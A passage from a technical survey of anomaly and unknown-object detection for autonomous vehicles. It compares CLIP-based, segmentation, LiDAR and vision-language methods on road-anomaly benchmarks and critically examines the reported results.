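Because the sentences are part of the detector, rewording them can change its performance as much as replacing the encoder. For construction sites, Greer and colleagues got a combined score of 0.564 with "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual". With "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard", which a person would consider interchangeable with the first pair, the score was 0.305, close to that of a detector that never raises an alarm. Lee and colleagues found that detection tended to get worse the further the reworded sentences were from the originals in CLIP's embedding space, with a correlation of about −0.42.

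Abnormal sentences can also be too broad. When the normal classes were breeds of pet, adding "a photo of a pet" to the abnormal sentences made detection significantly worse, because every normal image matched it. "An object on the road" would cause the same problem in a car, because it describes every other vehicle. The sentences also have to be short. The version of CLIP in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* accepts at most 77 tokens, or about 50 to 60 words, so a full account of a car's operational design domain would have to be split into many sentences.

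Descriptions of what is absent are a particular problem because captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so CLIP has few examples from which to learn how "no" changes a sentence's meaning. "A road with no pedestrians" still contains the word "pedestrians" and may match a crowded crossing quite well. The gap between 3 and 88 flagged images in Greer and Trivedi's experiment is consistent with this, but they used no sentences for detection, so the gap concerns absence in images rather than negation in text. "An empty road" is a safer description than "a road with no cars", although only a test on real frames can confirm that it works better. Descriptions that depend on a number, such as "three lanes of traffic", are also risky, because OpenAI listed counting objects among CLIP's weaknesses when it released the model in 2021.

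Small objects are difficult because a single vector represents the whole scene. Many COOOL hazards are less than 50 pixels wide and high. A common input size for CLIP is 224 pixels across. Shrinking a 1,280-pixel-wide frame to that size leaves a 50-pixel object about 9 pixels wide, narrower than the 14-pixel patches that a large version of the model divides images into. Greer and colleagues suggest that this loss of detail explains the poor result for road debris.

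Tu and colleagues found that CLIP is more robust than ImageNet classifiers when objects are smaller than usual. But each of their photographs has a main subject, and a tyre at the far end of a road would not be the main subject of a camera image. In the same tests, CLIP was less robust than the classifiers to unusual poses and partly visible objects, both of which are common in traffic.

A whole-scene vector also keeps little information about where things are. When Greer and colleagues gave a path-planning system vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, another general encoder, the system's average error over five seconds rose by about 30%. Only the position and surroundings of the stop sign on a billboard show that something is wrong, so comparing the whole scene with a sentence is unlikely to be enough. Using language to describe single objects, which the next section covers, avoids some of these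 difficulties.

### The Florida group's later work

The Florida group returned to the problem with a small physical car on an indoor track in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A network predicts whether the car will stay on the track, and the paper aims to make these predictions less confident in unfamiliar conditions. Its visual novelty score is a VAE's reconstruction error and does not use written descriptions.

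It separated normal frames from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.90 in darkness and 0.80 with blur. It reached 0.81 with disturbed steering and throttle commands or delayed camera images, which made the car drift into positions from which the track looked unfamiliar. The safety network's own confidence was almost useless for this purpose, with an average AUROC of 0.54.

The experiment did not compare reconstruction error with a language-based method, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 result. The paper proposes, as future work, a vision-language score to catch unfamiliar layouts and out-of-place objects that reconstruction error misses. The 2024 experiments did not test for either.

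## Finding unknown objects in camera images and LiDAR scans

One novelty score for a whole frame is enough for fog, because the car should slow down wherever the fog appears in the image. For an object such as a deer, the planner also needs to know where it is. If the deer is in the lane, the planner needs its distance and how much of the lane it blocks. If it is well off the road, braking hard could needlessly cause a rear-end collision. Two deer need separate outlines because they may run in different directions. OoDIS argues that a map of unusual pixels does not give planning or object tracking enough information, so its benchmark extends the labels of existing road-anomaly datasets to mark each unknown object separately.

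Camera methods usually score every pixel. Many LiDAR methods score only the boxes an object detector has drawn, which takes less computation but misses anything the detector failed to box.

### Confidence scores

Most camera methods start from a semantic segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. The usual training set is Cityscapes, with 19 classes. For each pixel, the network produces one number per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities, as *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax probability of class $k$ is

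$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Three common novelty scores use these numbers without any further training:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The example below uses three classes and invented logits.

| Pixel | Logits (car, truck, road) | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
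|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | (10, 4, 1) | 0.003 | −10 | −10.0 |
| Pick-up truck | (9, 9, 1) | 0.50 | −9 | −9.7 |
| Deer | (3, 0, −1) | 0.06 | −3 | −3.1 |

Maximum softmax ranks the pick-up as most novel, because the network splits its probability between two classes that both fit. It classifies the deer as a car with 94% confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Maximum logit and energy rank the deer as most novel, because no class fits it well. The magnitudes of these two scores differ by at most $\log K$ for $K$ classes, or about 2.9 for 19 classes.

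On real images, the maximum logit often works better than the maximum softmax. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists average precisions of 18.8 out of 100 for maximum logit and 6.0 for maximum softmax on Lost & Found, a set of small obstacles. Both scores perform poorly, with false-alarm rates at 95% recall of 38% for maximum logit and 46% for maximum softmax. The order reverses on LiDAR objects, as shown below, so engineers have to test these scores on their own detector.

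### Training with pasted-in objects

A network can also learn from examples of what it should not recognise. In outlier exposure, engineers cut objects out of a general photo collection such as COCO, paste them into Cityscapes streets, and train the network to be unsure about the pasted pixels. One method, Meta-OOD, measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

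which is zero when the network is certain and reaches $\log 19 = 2.9$ when all 19 classes are equally likely. Training lowers the usual classification error on the street and raises $H$ on the pasted objects. Another method, PEBAL, gives the network an extra option to abstain.

Yan and Elger's tables list results for one method, RbA, with and without outlier exposure. On RoadAnomaly, a set of web images, training with pasted objects raised RbA's average precision from 78.5 to 85.4 and cut its false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 11.8% to 6.9%.

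However, pasted objects come from other photographs with different textures and lighting, so the network may learn to detect those differences instead of things that do not belong on a road. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, give the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. They built more than 6,000 training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes onto the road, where the texture matches but the position is wrong. Adding these images to two other sources of anomalies raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1 to 94.1, though part of the gain may come from having more training images.

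Training on more images of ordinary streets also reduces false alarms, because fewer normal scenes then differ from the training data. The supplement to *RbA* (2023) reports that adding street images from the Mapillary dataset lowered the false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 11.6% to 4.6%.

### From pixels to masks

Scoring pixels one at a time tends to break an object into fragments and to flag the blurred borders between familiar objects. Many newer methods build on Mask2Former, a network that proposes about 100 masks, each covering one region of the image. Mask $q$ comes with a class probability $c_q(k)$ for each class and a strength $m_q(x)$ between 0 and 1 at each pixel $x$. The novelty score combines them:

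$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k \sum_q c_q(k)\, m_q(x).$$

Suppose a road mask covers one pixel of a deer with strength 0.1 and is 98% likely to be road. Another mask covers the pixel with strength 0.9, but its most likely class is pedestrian, at only 30%. Road contributes 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 and pedestrian contributes 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. The pixel's score is one minus the larger value, or 0.73. The rest of the deer lies in the same mask and gets a similar score, so the whole animal shows up as one region.

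Mask2Anomaly, from *Unmasking Anomalies in Road Scene Segmentation* (2023), trains such masks with outliers and then filters them to remove false alarms. RbA treats a region as unknown if it fits none of the known classes. Maskomaly needs no extra training. It uses four of Mask2Former's masks that were found to respond to anomalies, so the masks would have to be chosen again if the network were retrained.

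Engineers still have to choose a threshold to get an outline from a score map. *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) shows that existing methods produce good outlines only within a narrow range of thresholds. Its method, S2M, turns high scores into boxes and passes them to a general segmentation model, which outlines the object.

A method can score well on individual pixels and still outline objects poorly. *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation* (Song and Lee, 2025) compared S2M with RPL+CoroCL, a pixel-based method, on five datasets. RPL+CoroCL had the higher pixel average precision, 84.0 against 80.3, but S2M had the higher mean F1 on a measure that counts whole objects, 61.5 against 20.8. S2M would be the better choice for a planner that depends on where each object begins and ends, provided that the car has enough computing power. Mu and colleagues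 report that S2M took 0.28 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card.

### Fishyscapes, RoadAnomaly and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Researchers compare camera methods mainly on three benchmarks, which together contain five sets of images. For four of the sets, the organisers publish labels for a few validation images and withhold the rest for testing.

| Image set | Content | Images with public labels | Images with withheld labels |
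|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Small real obstacles on the road | 100 | 275 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Objects pasted into Cityscapes images | 30 | 1,000 |
| RoadAnomaly | Web images of animals, rocks and debris | 60 | None |
| RoadAnomaly21 (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | Varied anomalies anywhere in the image | 10 | 100 |
| RoadObstacle21 (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | Small obstacles on the road, some at night or in bad weather | 30 | 327 |

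*Segment Me If You Can*, by Chan, Lis and colleagues, has two tracks that define anomalies differently. The anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, counts anything outside the Cityscapes classes, while the obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, counts anything on the road that is not drivable surface. Networks trained with outlier exposure have an advantage on Fishyscapes Static because its anomalies are pasted into the images, like the outliers they were trained on.

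In July 2026, Mu and colleagues published a comparison on SegmentMeIfYouCan's withheld labels. The false-alarm rates are shares of normal pixels, at 95% recall.

| Method | Average precision, anomaly track | False-alarm rate, anomaly track | Average precision, obstacle track | False-alarm rate, obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |
| UNO | 96.3 | 2.0% | 93.2 | 0.20% |
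| UEM | 95.6 | 4.7% | 94.4 | 0.10% |
| Maskomaly | 93.4 | 6.9% | – | – |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 4.9% | 95.3 | 0.07% |
| RbA | 90.9 | 11.6% | 91.8 | 0.50% |
| ContMAV | 90.0 | 2.7% | – | – |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 | 14.6% | 93.3 | 0.20% |
| OoDDINO | 85.6 | 7.7% | 94.5 | 0.05% |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 54.3% | 88.9 | 0.30% |
| PEBAL | 49.1 | 40.8% | 5.0 | 12.7% |

LARAD has the best average precision on the anomaly track, and MultiShiftSeg has the best on the obstacle track. Neither uses written descriptions. OoDDINO has the lowest false-alarm rate on the obstacle track, and it does build on Grounding DINO, the text-prompted detector whose encoder did well in Keser and colleagues' tests.

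Even the best rates leave many false alarms. In an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, 2.5% of the pixels is about 23,000, enough to fill a square 150 pixels wide. Mu and colleagues show LARAD wrongly flagging a carriage and some distant mountains. A false alarm about mountains doesn't matter if the car checks only the road ahead, but one about a carriage in its lane could make it brake.

The ranking also changes with the test set. PixOOD is second to last on the anomaly track, but its average precision on Lost & Found is 93.6, compared with 77.8 for LARAD. LARAD's false-alarm rate there is 11.6%. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weakness on this test set to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles such as a lost tyre.

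### VL-Anomaly and the names of known classes

In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (March 2026) observe that vision-only methods often flag ordinary sky and trees because of an unusual cloud or colour. Their system, VL-Anomaly, uses language to reduce these false alarms. Without describing any unknown objects, it adds CLIP's knowledge of the 19 known classes to Mask2Anomaly, so that a strange-looking tree can still match the word "tree".

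Each class gets a prompt made of 16 adjustable vectors followed by the class name, and CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt for class $k$ into a vector $t_k$. A small attention network, the aligner, converts the image features at each pixel $i$ into a vector $v_i$ of the same length. If $y_i$ is the correct class, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(v_i,\, t_{y_i})/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\text{sim}(v_i,\, t_k)/\tau}}.$$

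This is CLIP's training loss applied to pixels and class names instead of images and captions. A matching loss aligns whole masks with the same class vectors. Both CLIP and the segmentation network stay frozen during this training.

When the system runs, it computes three familiarity scores for each class: the segmentation network's confidence, the similarity between the aligned pixel and the class prompt, and the similarity between the whole image and the class prompt. The novelty score is

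$$s = 1 - \max_k \left(0.7\, S_{\text{conf}}^{(k)} + 0.2\, S_{\text{text}}^{(k)} + 0.1\, S_{\text{img}}^{(k)}\right).$$

Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.5 at a pixel on an odd tree and at a pixel on a deer, and the whole-image score for the leading class is 0.2 for both. If the tree pixel has a text similarity of 0.8, its novelty score is 1 − (0.35 + 0.16 + 0.02) = 0.47. If the deer pixel has a text similarity of 0.2, its novelty score is 1 − (0.35 + 0.04 + 0.02) = 0.59. The two pixels have the same confidence, so the difference comes from text similarity. The whole-image score is the same at every pixel for a given class, so it cannot locate an unknown object by itself.

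He and colleagues compare the system with what they describe as their own run of Mask2Anomaly.

| Image set | False-alarm rate, Mask2Anomaly | False-alarm rate, VL-Anomaly | Average precision, Mask2Anomaly | Average precision, VL-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.6% | 3.5% | 88.7 | 95.1 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 93.3 | 91.0 |
| RoadAnomaly | 13.2% | 12.9% | 79.7 | 79.2 |
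| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 4.4% | 8.4% | 46.0 | 69.5 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1.9% | 2.3% | 90.4 | 90.7 |

The drop from 14.6% to 3.5% probably compares results on different images. He and colleagues had access only to the public labels, which cover 10 images for RoadAnomaly21. Yet their figures for Mask2Anomaly on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks are identical to those Mu and colleagues list for the withheld test images. The match is especially odd because He and colleagues ran Mask2Anomaly without its mask-refinement stage. Their figures for PEBAL also match the withheld results.

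The Mask2Anomaly row also lists two numbers that cannot both describe the same scores on the same images: a false-alarm rate of 14.6% at 95% recall and an AUROC of 99.7%. If the first number is right, recall is below 95% at every lower false-alarm rate. The area above the ROC curve is then at least 0.146 × 0.05 = 0.0073, so the AUROC can be at most 99.3%.

Results on validation and test images can differ widely. For DenseHybrid, an older method, He and colleagues list a false-alarm rate of 9.8% on RoadAnomaly21, while Yan and Elger list 52.7% in their table of validation results.

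The large gain in average precision on Lost & Found has the same problem. The baseline figures of 46.0 and 4.4% match those in Mu and colleagues' table, but Yan and Elger list Mask2Anomaly at 69.4 and 9.5% on the validation images. VL-Anomaly's 69.5 and 8.4% would be almost no improvement over those figures.

RoadAnomaly offers a fairer comparison because it has no separate test images. Static probably does too, since the baseline figures there differ from the published ones, which suggests that the baseline was rerun. The two systems perform almost equally on both sets, so the results give little reason to think that using the names of known classes reduces false alarms.

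He and colleagues tested individual components only on Lost & Found, where the effects appear modest. Replacing hand-written prompts with learned ones raised average precision from 64.0 to 69.7 and left the false-alarm rate at 9.2%. Adding the whole-image score lowered that rate to 8.4% but slowed the system from 7.9 to 6.7 images per second. He and colleagues acknowledge adjusting the three weights by hand on several datasets, which may make the results somewhat optimistic.

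### Words for unknown objects

Song and Lee use text to represent unknown objects as well as known ones. They sample 10,000 words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and keep those whose CLIP vectors are far from the vectors of the known classes. They sort these words into 50 groups by distance, average the vectors in each group, and train a prompt for each group. The prompts guide a Mask2Former network in detecting unknown objects. Because the words cover many kinds of things, developers don't have to list unknown objects, such as deer, in advance.

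Training still relies on COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes. To add variety, Song and Lee inject random noise into the network's internal features for the pasted objects, but not for the street.

The component tests suggest that the words help but that the range of distances matters little. Average precision was 92.15 without the word groups, 98.95 with one group, and 99.03 with 50. Whole-object F1 rose only from 87.0 with one group to 88.0 with 50. These figures are for Fishyscapes Static, whose pasted objects resemble the training images, so they are weaker evidence about real obstacles. On Lost & Found, the complete system had a false-alarm rate of 15.0%, compared with 2.5% for RPL+CoroCL, which uses no text.

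Their SegmentMeIfYouCan columns, like VL-Anomaly's, appear to mix validation and test results. They also list PEBAL's average precision on the obstacle track as 86.4. The average printed in the same row implies a value of about 5, which is the figure in Mu and colleagues' table.

Yan and Elger use a different method, which needs no training. Their system takes Mask2Former's road mask, fills in its outline, and treats any holes in the original mask as possible obstacles. CLIP then compares each hole with sentences about the 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any sentence matches with a probability above 0.8, the system rules out the object as a known class. The search for holes could miss an object at the edge of the road, because the object may leave a notch in the outline instead.

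On Lost & Found, the road outline and the CLIP check together raised Maskomaly's average precision from 17.2 to 67.4. Yan and Elger do not test the two separately, so the road outline may account for most of the gain. Adding general sentences such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised average precision further, to 75.0, which is clearer evidence that language helps. But the same sentences made no difference on Static or RoadObstacle21 and added only 0.3 on RoadAnomaly.

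RoadAnomaly is the easiest dataset for comparing methods that use text with those that don't, because all its labels are public. The figures for methods without text come from Mu and colleagues, except Maskomaly's, which Yan and Elger measured.

| Method | Uses text | Average precision | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | No | 96.4 | 4.3% |
| LARAD | No | 94.1 | 4.0% |
| UEM | No | 92.9 | 9.0% |
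| UNO | No | 88.5 | 7.4% |
| Song and Lee | Yes | 81.6 | 8.0% |
| Mask2Anomaly | No | 79.7 | 13.5% |
| VL-Anomaly | Yes | 79.2 | 12.9% |
| Yan and Elger | Yes | 75.6 | 28.9% |
| Maskomaly | No | 73.2 | 28.9% |

The top four systems do not use text, so language is unnecessary for strong results. The table does not show that language is harmful, because these systems also differ from the others in their encoders and training data. LARAD, for example, uses a large DINOv2 encoder, while VL-Anomaly uses the smaller ResNet-50. In the two closest pairs, VL-Anomaly with Mask2Anomaly and Yan and Elger's system with Maskomaly, the benefit of language on these images is at most two or three points of average precision.

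Language may be more useful after a drive than during it. In 2024, Shoeb and co-authors combined road-anomaly segmentation with a model that relates images and text, so that engineers could search recorded video for unknown obstacles by typing a description. After learning of a near miss with a deer, an engineer could search for earlier encounters and add them to the training or test data. Imperfect matches do little harm here because a person can check the results and the vehicle doesn't rely on them for immediate warnings.

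### ALOOD: matching LiDAR objects to sentences

A LiDAR scan contains much less detail than a photograph. Li and colleagues point out that the points are sparse, that their density varies, and that scans of real objects are incomplete. But a scan measures an object's real dimensions, which matter a great deal for detecting unknown objects.

ALOOD, published in March 2026, adds an unknown-object check to a LiDAR detector called CenterPoint. Kösel and colleagues first train CenterPoint on known classes and then freeze it, so the check cannot affect its ordinary detections. CenterPoint converts the scan into a map of features seen from above and draws a box around each object. A small convolutional network adapts this map, and ALOOD takes the features $f_j$ at the centre of box $j$. It mixes in a summary of the whole scene,

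$$\tilde{f}_j = 0.9 f_j + 0.1 f_{\text{scene}},$$

and appends 64 numbers computed from the box's position, size and orientation. A single linear layer then turns the result into a vector $v_j$ of the same length as CLIP's text vectors.

To train the added layers, Kösel and colleagues write a sentence for each labelled object. Each sentence gives the object's class, and some add its position, dimensions and orientation. CLIP's text encoder, which also stays frozen, converts the sentences into vectors. The training loss pulls each object towards the sentences for its own class and away from those for other classes. Unlike CLIP's original loss, it allows several correct matches, because one batch may contain many cars. The training scenes contain no unknown objects.

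In the car, ALOOD compares each object with one stored sentence vector $t_i$ per known class, so it does not need to run CLIP. The familiarity score is

$$\|v_j\| \max_i \text{sim}(v_j, t_i),$$

and objects below a threshold count as unknown. For example, a car with a vector of length 10 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 5.0, while a deer with a length of 4 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 2.4. Similarity alone would make the deer look more familiar. The length helps because training strengthens the network's response to known objects only.

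Multiplying by the length also simplifies the formula. Since $\text{sim}(v_j, t_i) = v_j \cdot t_i / (\|v_j\|\,\|t_i\|)$, the lengths of $v_j$ cancel and the score becomes

$$\max_i \frac{v_j \cdot t_i}{\|t_i\|}.$$

This score is the maximum logit of an ordinary linear classifier whose weights are CLIP's vectors for the class names. In the finished system, these vectors are fixed directions, one per known class. Kösel and colleagues did not test whether arbitrary directions would work as well.

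### ALOOD against methods without language

The main competitor is the 2024 system by Kösel and colleagues. Its scoring network, described earlier, learns from artificial unknown objects, which they make by randomly enlarging or shrinking known ones. A car shrunk to the size of a dog, for instance, has a familiar shape but an impossible size.

The comparison uses two versions of CenterPoint, one that divides space into small blocks (voxels) and one that divides it into vertical columns (pillars). The table reports FPR95, which in this LiDAR work means the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

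| Method | Miss rate, voxels | Average precision for unknown objects, voxels | Miss rate, pillars | Average precision for unknown objects, pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 44.6% | 13.7 | 46.0% | 19.3 |
| Maximum logit | 55.9% | 10.0 | 66.9% | 11.2 |
| Energy | 73.8% | 5.3 | 89.2% | 5.7 |
| Rescaling | 37.0% | 24.7 | 66.7% | 10.2 |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 21.5 | 38.8% | 24.7 |

In the voxel version of the detector, the rescaling method, which uses no language, does slightly better than ALOOD. Kösel and colleagues attribute this partly to the many small unknown objects in the test data, which resemble the method's artificially shrunken ones. In the pillar version, the rescaling method does worse than maximum softmax, while ALOOD's miss rate barely changes. ALOOD's advantage is therefore its consistency across two versions of one detector. Showing that this holds more widely would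 require tests on other detectors.

Most of ALOOD's improvement over maximum softmax comes from the box measurements. Without them, the voxel version of ALOOD missed between 46% and 48% of unknown objects, slightly more than maximum softmax did. With them and the adapted feature map, it missed 37.3%, whether or not it included the scene summary. The wording of the sentences mattered much less. "A pedestrian", "This object is a pedestrian" and "A photo of a pedestrian", each followed by the spatial details, gave miss rates between 37.0% and 38.0%. Greer and colleagues found a much larger effect when they reworded descriptions of whole scenes.

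ALOOD's average precision is 99.8 for known objects but only 21.5 for unknown ones, largely because the test data contain 204,528 labelled known objects and only 4,513 unknown ones. If the detector had boxed all of them, then at the threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, ALOOD would accept about 194,300 known objects and 1,680 unknown ones, so 99% of the accepted objects would be known. It would flag about 10,230 known objects and 2,830 unknown ones as unknown, so only 22% of its alarms would be correct.

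### Objects without a box

ALOOD, the rescaling method and the confidence scores in the last table apply only to objects for which the detector proposes a box. The published miss rates exclude objects without a box, so the real miss rates are higher. If a detector boxed 60% of the deer present and ALOOD flagged 63% of those, the system would recognise 38% of the deer as unknown (0.60 × 0.63).

More training on the detector's boxes does not solve this. When the detector was confident in a box that matched no labelled object, Soum-Fontez and co-authors treated the box as an example of an unknown object. Kösel and colleagues counter that this works only if the training scenes contain unknown objects and the detector can locate them.

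Scoring every pixel removes the need for a bounding box, but the network can still confidently label a small tyre as road. The LiDAR equivalent is to score every point. *ReinSeg* (2026) does this on a road-anomaly benchmark called STU, and also uses camera images. The 1,960 test scans contain 193,879,969 points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies, or about 45 of the 99,000 points in an average scan. A detector that found 95% of the anomalous points and falsely flagged only 1% of the normal ones would flag about 1.9 million normal points and 83,000 anomalous ones, a precision of 4%. A car would therefore have to group neighbouring points into objects, or wait until the same anomaly appears in several scans, before acting on an alarm.

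## Asking a vision-language model whether a scene is abnormal

A stop sign printed on a billboard can pass every check that examines objects individually, because only its setting is unusual. Engineers could add "a stop sign on a billboard" to the sentences used by a CLIP-based detector, but only if they had thought of the case beforehand. A generative vision-language model (VLM) gives written answers to questions about images, so engineers can ask it the more general question of whether anything in the scene is abnormal. Its training data include a great deal about billboards, traffic signs and where each belongs.

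### Why distance scores miss the billboard

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) defines contextual anomalies, which it calls semantic anomalies, by the relations between objects. Let $R(a, b)$ be the relation between objects $a$ and $b$, and let $C$ be the set of relations that make sense on a road. The scene is abnormal if $R(a, b)$ is outside $C$ for at least one pair of objects.

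A traffic light carried on a truck meets this condition, although traffic lights and trucks are both common.

A distance score compares a summary of the whole image with summaries of the training images. If the training images include billboards and stop signs, the features of both are familiar, and the summary may barely reflect that a stop sign is printed on a billboard. A more detailed summary would not be enough, because the detector also needs some knowledge of which combinations of objects matter. Fifty kinds of object form 2,450 ordered pairs, and with ten possible relations between the objects in each pair, there are 24,500 combinations. Any training set will lack many harmless ones, so a detector that flagged every new combination would constantly raise false alarms.

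Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could supply that knowledge. In the CARLA simulator, a car encountered stop signs on billboards, trucks carrying traffic lights, and strange objects such as an elephant. Twice a second, an object detector that accepts text prompts turned the camera image into a list of phrases. An OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003, judged whether anything on the list might confuse the car. For comparison, they computed the Mahalanobis distance of a conventional object detector's features and SCOD, a score that estimates how uncertain that detector is about its labels.

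| | Language model | Mahalanobis | SCOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard stop signs caught (of 16) | 94% | 31% | 13% |
| Traffic lights on trucks caught (of 19) | 84% | 47% | 63% |
| Strange objects caught (of 15) | 100% | 67% | 7% |
| False alarms on drives with ordinary stop signs | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| False alarms on drives with ordinary traffic lights | 46% | 4% | 4% |

The counting rule favours monitors that raise many alarms. A single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as catching it, but every observation without an anomaly counted separately. The language model's overall false-alarm rate was 22%, and a monitor that flagged observations at random at that rate would have a 71% chance of catching an anomaly that stayed in view for five observations. The rule casts less doubt on the billboard result, because on those drives the language model flagged 14% of the observations without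 an anomaly, compared with 30% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Most of the language model's mistakes came from incorrect descriptions by the object detector. In one case, the detector described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied correct descriptions, the language model detected every anomaly and its overall false-alarm rate fell to 8%. This is a good reason to use a model that can examine the image itself.

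The language model caught 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD caught 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. Asking the language model about the scene therefore complements an error monitor but cannot replace it.

### A fast check before a slow answer

Large language models are too slow to question about every frame. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore put a quick novelty check in front. It uses a small language model to encode the current observation as a vector $e_t$ and compares it with stored vectors $e_i$ from normal operation:

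$$s(e_t) = -\max_i\, \text{sim}(e_i, e_t).$$

Sinha and colleagues report that this quick check detected anomalies better than GPT-4 did by reasoning step by step. It ran 20 times a second on an embedded Nvidia computer, 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet. That ratio implies about 18 seconds per GPT-4 query. After an alarm, a larger model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous, while the planner keeps its safe options available.

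The larger model can filter out harmless novelty, such as a billboard in an unfamiliar style, but it receives only the scenes that the quick check flags. If the quick check catches 80% of dangerous anomalies and the larger model classifies 90% of those correctly, the car responds to only 72% of all dangerous anomalies.

### SAVANT's four layers

Brusnicki and colleagues' system, SAVANT, gives the VLM the image directly and breaks the question into parts. In four separate queries, the VLM describes the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment, including weather and light. In a fifth query, it receives the image and all four descriptions and classifies the scene as normal or abnormal.

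The test used 1,020 real road images, half of them anomalous. Because there are equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, the false-alarm rate is $r(1-p)/p$, where $r$ is recall and $p$ is precision.

| Model and method | Queries | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plain yes-or-no question | 1 | 62% | 79% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one question covering the four layers | 1 | 94% | 71% | 38% |
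| Gemini 2.0 Flash, full SAVANT | 5 | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, full SAVANT with optimised prompts | 5 | 90% | 87% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain question | 1 | 48% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 1 | 91% | 97% | 3% |

Naming the four layers in one question was enough to raise Gemini's recall, but it also increased false alarms. The separate descriptions mainly reduced those false alarms. Small models gained little from the procedure. Full SAVANT raised the accuracy of the untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55% to 59% but lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter version from 50% to 45%.

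The fine-tuned model has the best figures, but its test was favourable. Gemini drafted the labels for both the training and the test images, and two people then corrected them. Reviewers may let a plausible draft stand, so the test probably favours models that judge scenes as Gemini does. About 61% of the 5,078 reviewed images counted as anomalous, including some with unusual weather or road surfaces rather than misplaced objects, so the 97% precision is weak evidence of how well the model handles billboards in particular. Brusnicki and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model surpasses larger commercial ones, but most of those received only the plain question.

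### A 7-billion-parameter observer

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare et al., 2026) examines whether a vision-language model could check the road continuously. The proposed observer runs once or twice a second alongside the driving system and hands control to a fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly. It uses Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an Nvidia model fine-tuned for robotics, and answers in a single word to save time.

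The video test used 224 clips from practice material for the British hazard perception test. Each input was a window of five frames covering five seconds. The model was also tested with its weights stored in BF16 (16 bits), INT8 (8 bits) and NF4 (4 bits), because using fewer bits per weight saves memory.

| Format | Hazards caught (of 66) | Normal windows flagged (of 180) | Precision | Accuracy | Time per window |
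|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 51 (77.3%) | 84 (46.7%) | 37.8% | 59.8% | 0.485 s |
| INT8 | 50 (75.8%) | 81 (45.0%) | 38.2% | 60.6% | 0.787 s |
| NF4 | 7 (10.6%) | 18 (10.0%) | 28.0% | 68.7% | 0.436 s |

The 16-bit model catches about three quarters of the hazards, but it also flags almost half of the normal windows. Hazards make up 27% of this test, so precision would be far lower on ordinary roads, where hazards are rarer.

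The model has its highest accuracy with NF4, but it is nearly useless for detecting hazards because it flags hazardous and normal windows at almost the same rate. Accuracy rises because most windows are normal and the model now labels most windows normal. Always answering "Normal" would score 73%. NF4 did slightly better than INT8 on still images, so engineers who tested only those could have chosen the format that fails on video.

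The abstract gives a time of about 500 milliseconds for a different 4-bit format, NVFP4, but the 0.485 seconds in the paper's results is for BF16. The paper reports no accuracy for NVFP4, which may not match the accuracy of the 16-bit model, given the NF4 results.

The still-image test used 2,162 pictures, of which 1,715 showed damaged roads and 447 showed clean ones. With NF4 and a detailed prompt, the model flagged 806 of the damaged roads and 168 of the clean ones, for a recall of 47.0% and a precision of 82.8%. But 79.3% of the pictures showed damage, so flagging pictures at random would give a precision of 79.3%. With equal numbers of damaged and clean roads, the model's precision would be about 56%. (The two groups also came from different datasets, which helps to explain a near-perfect score for a pixel-based detector in the same study.)

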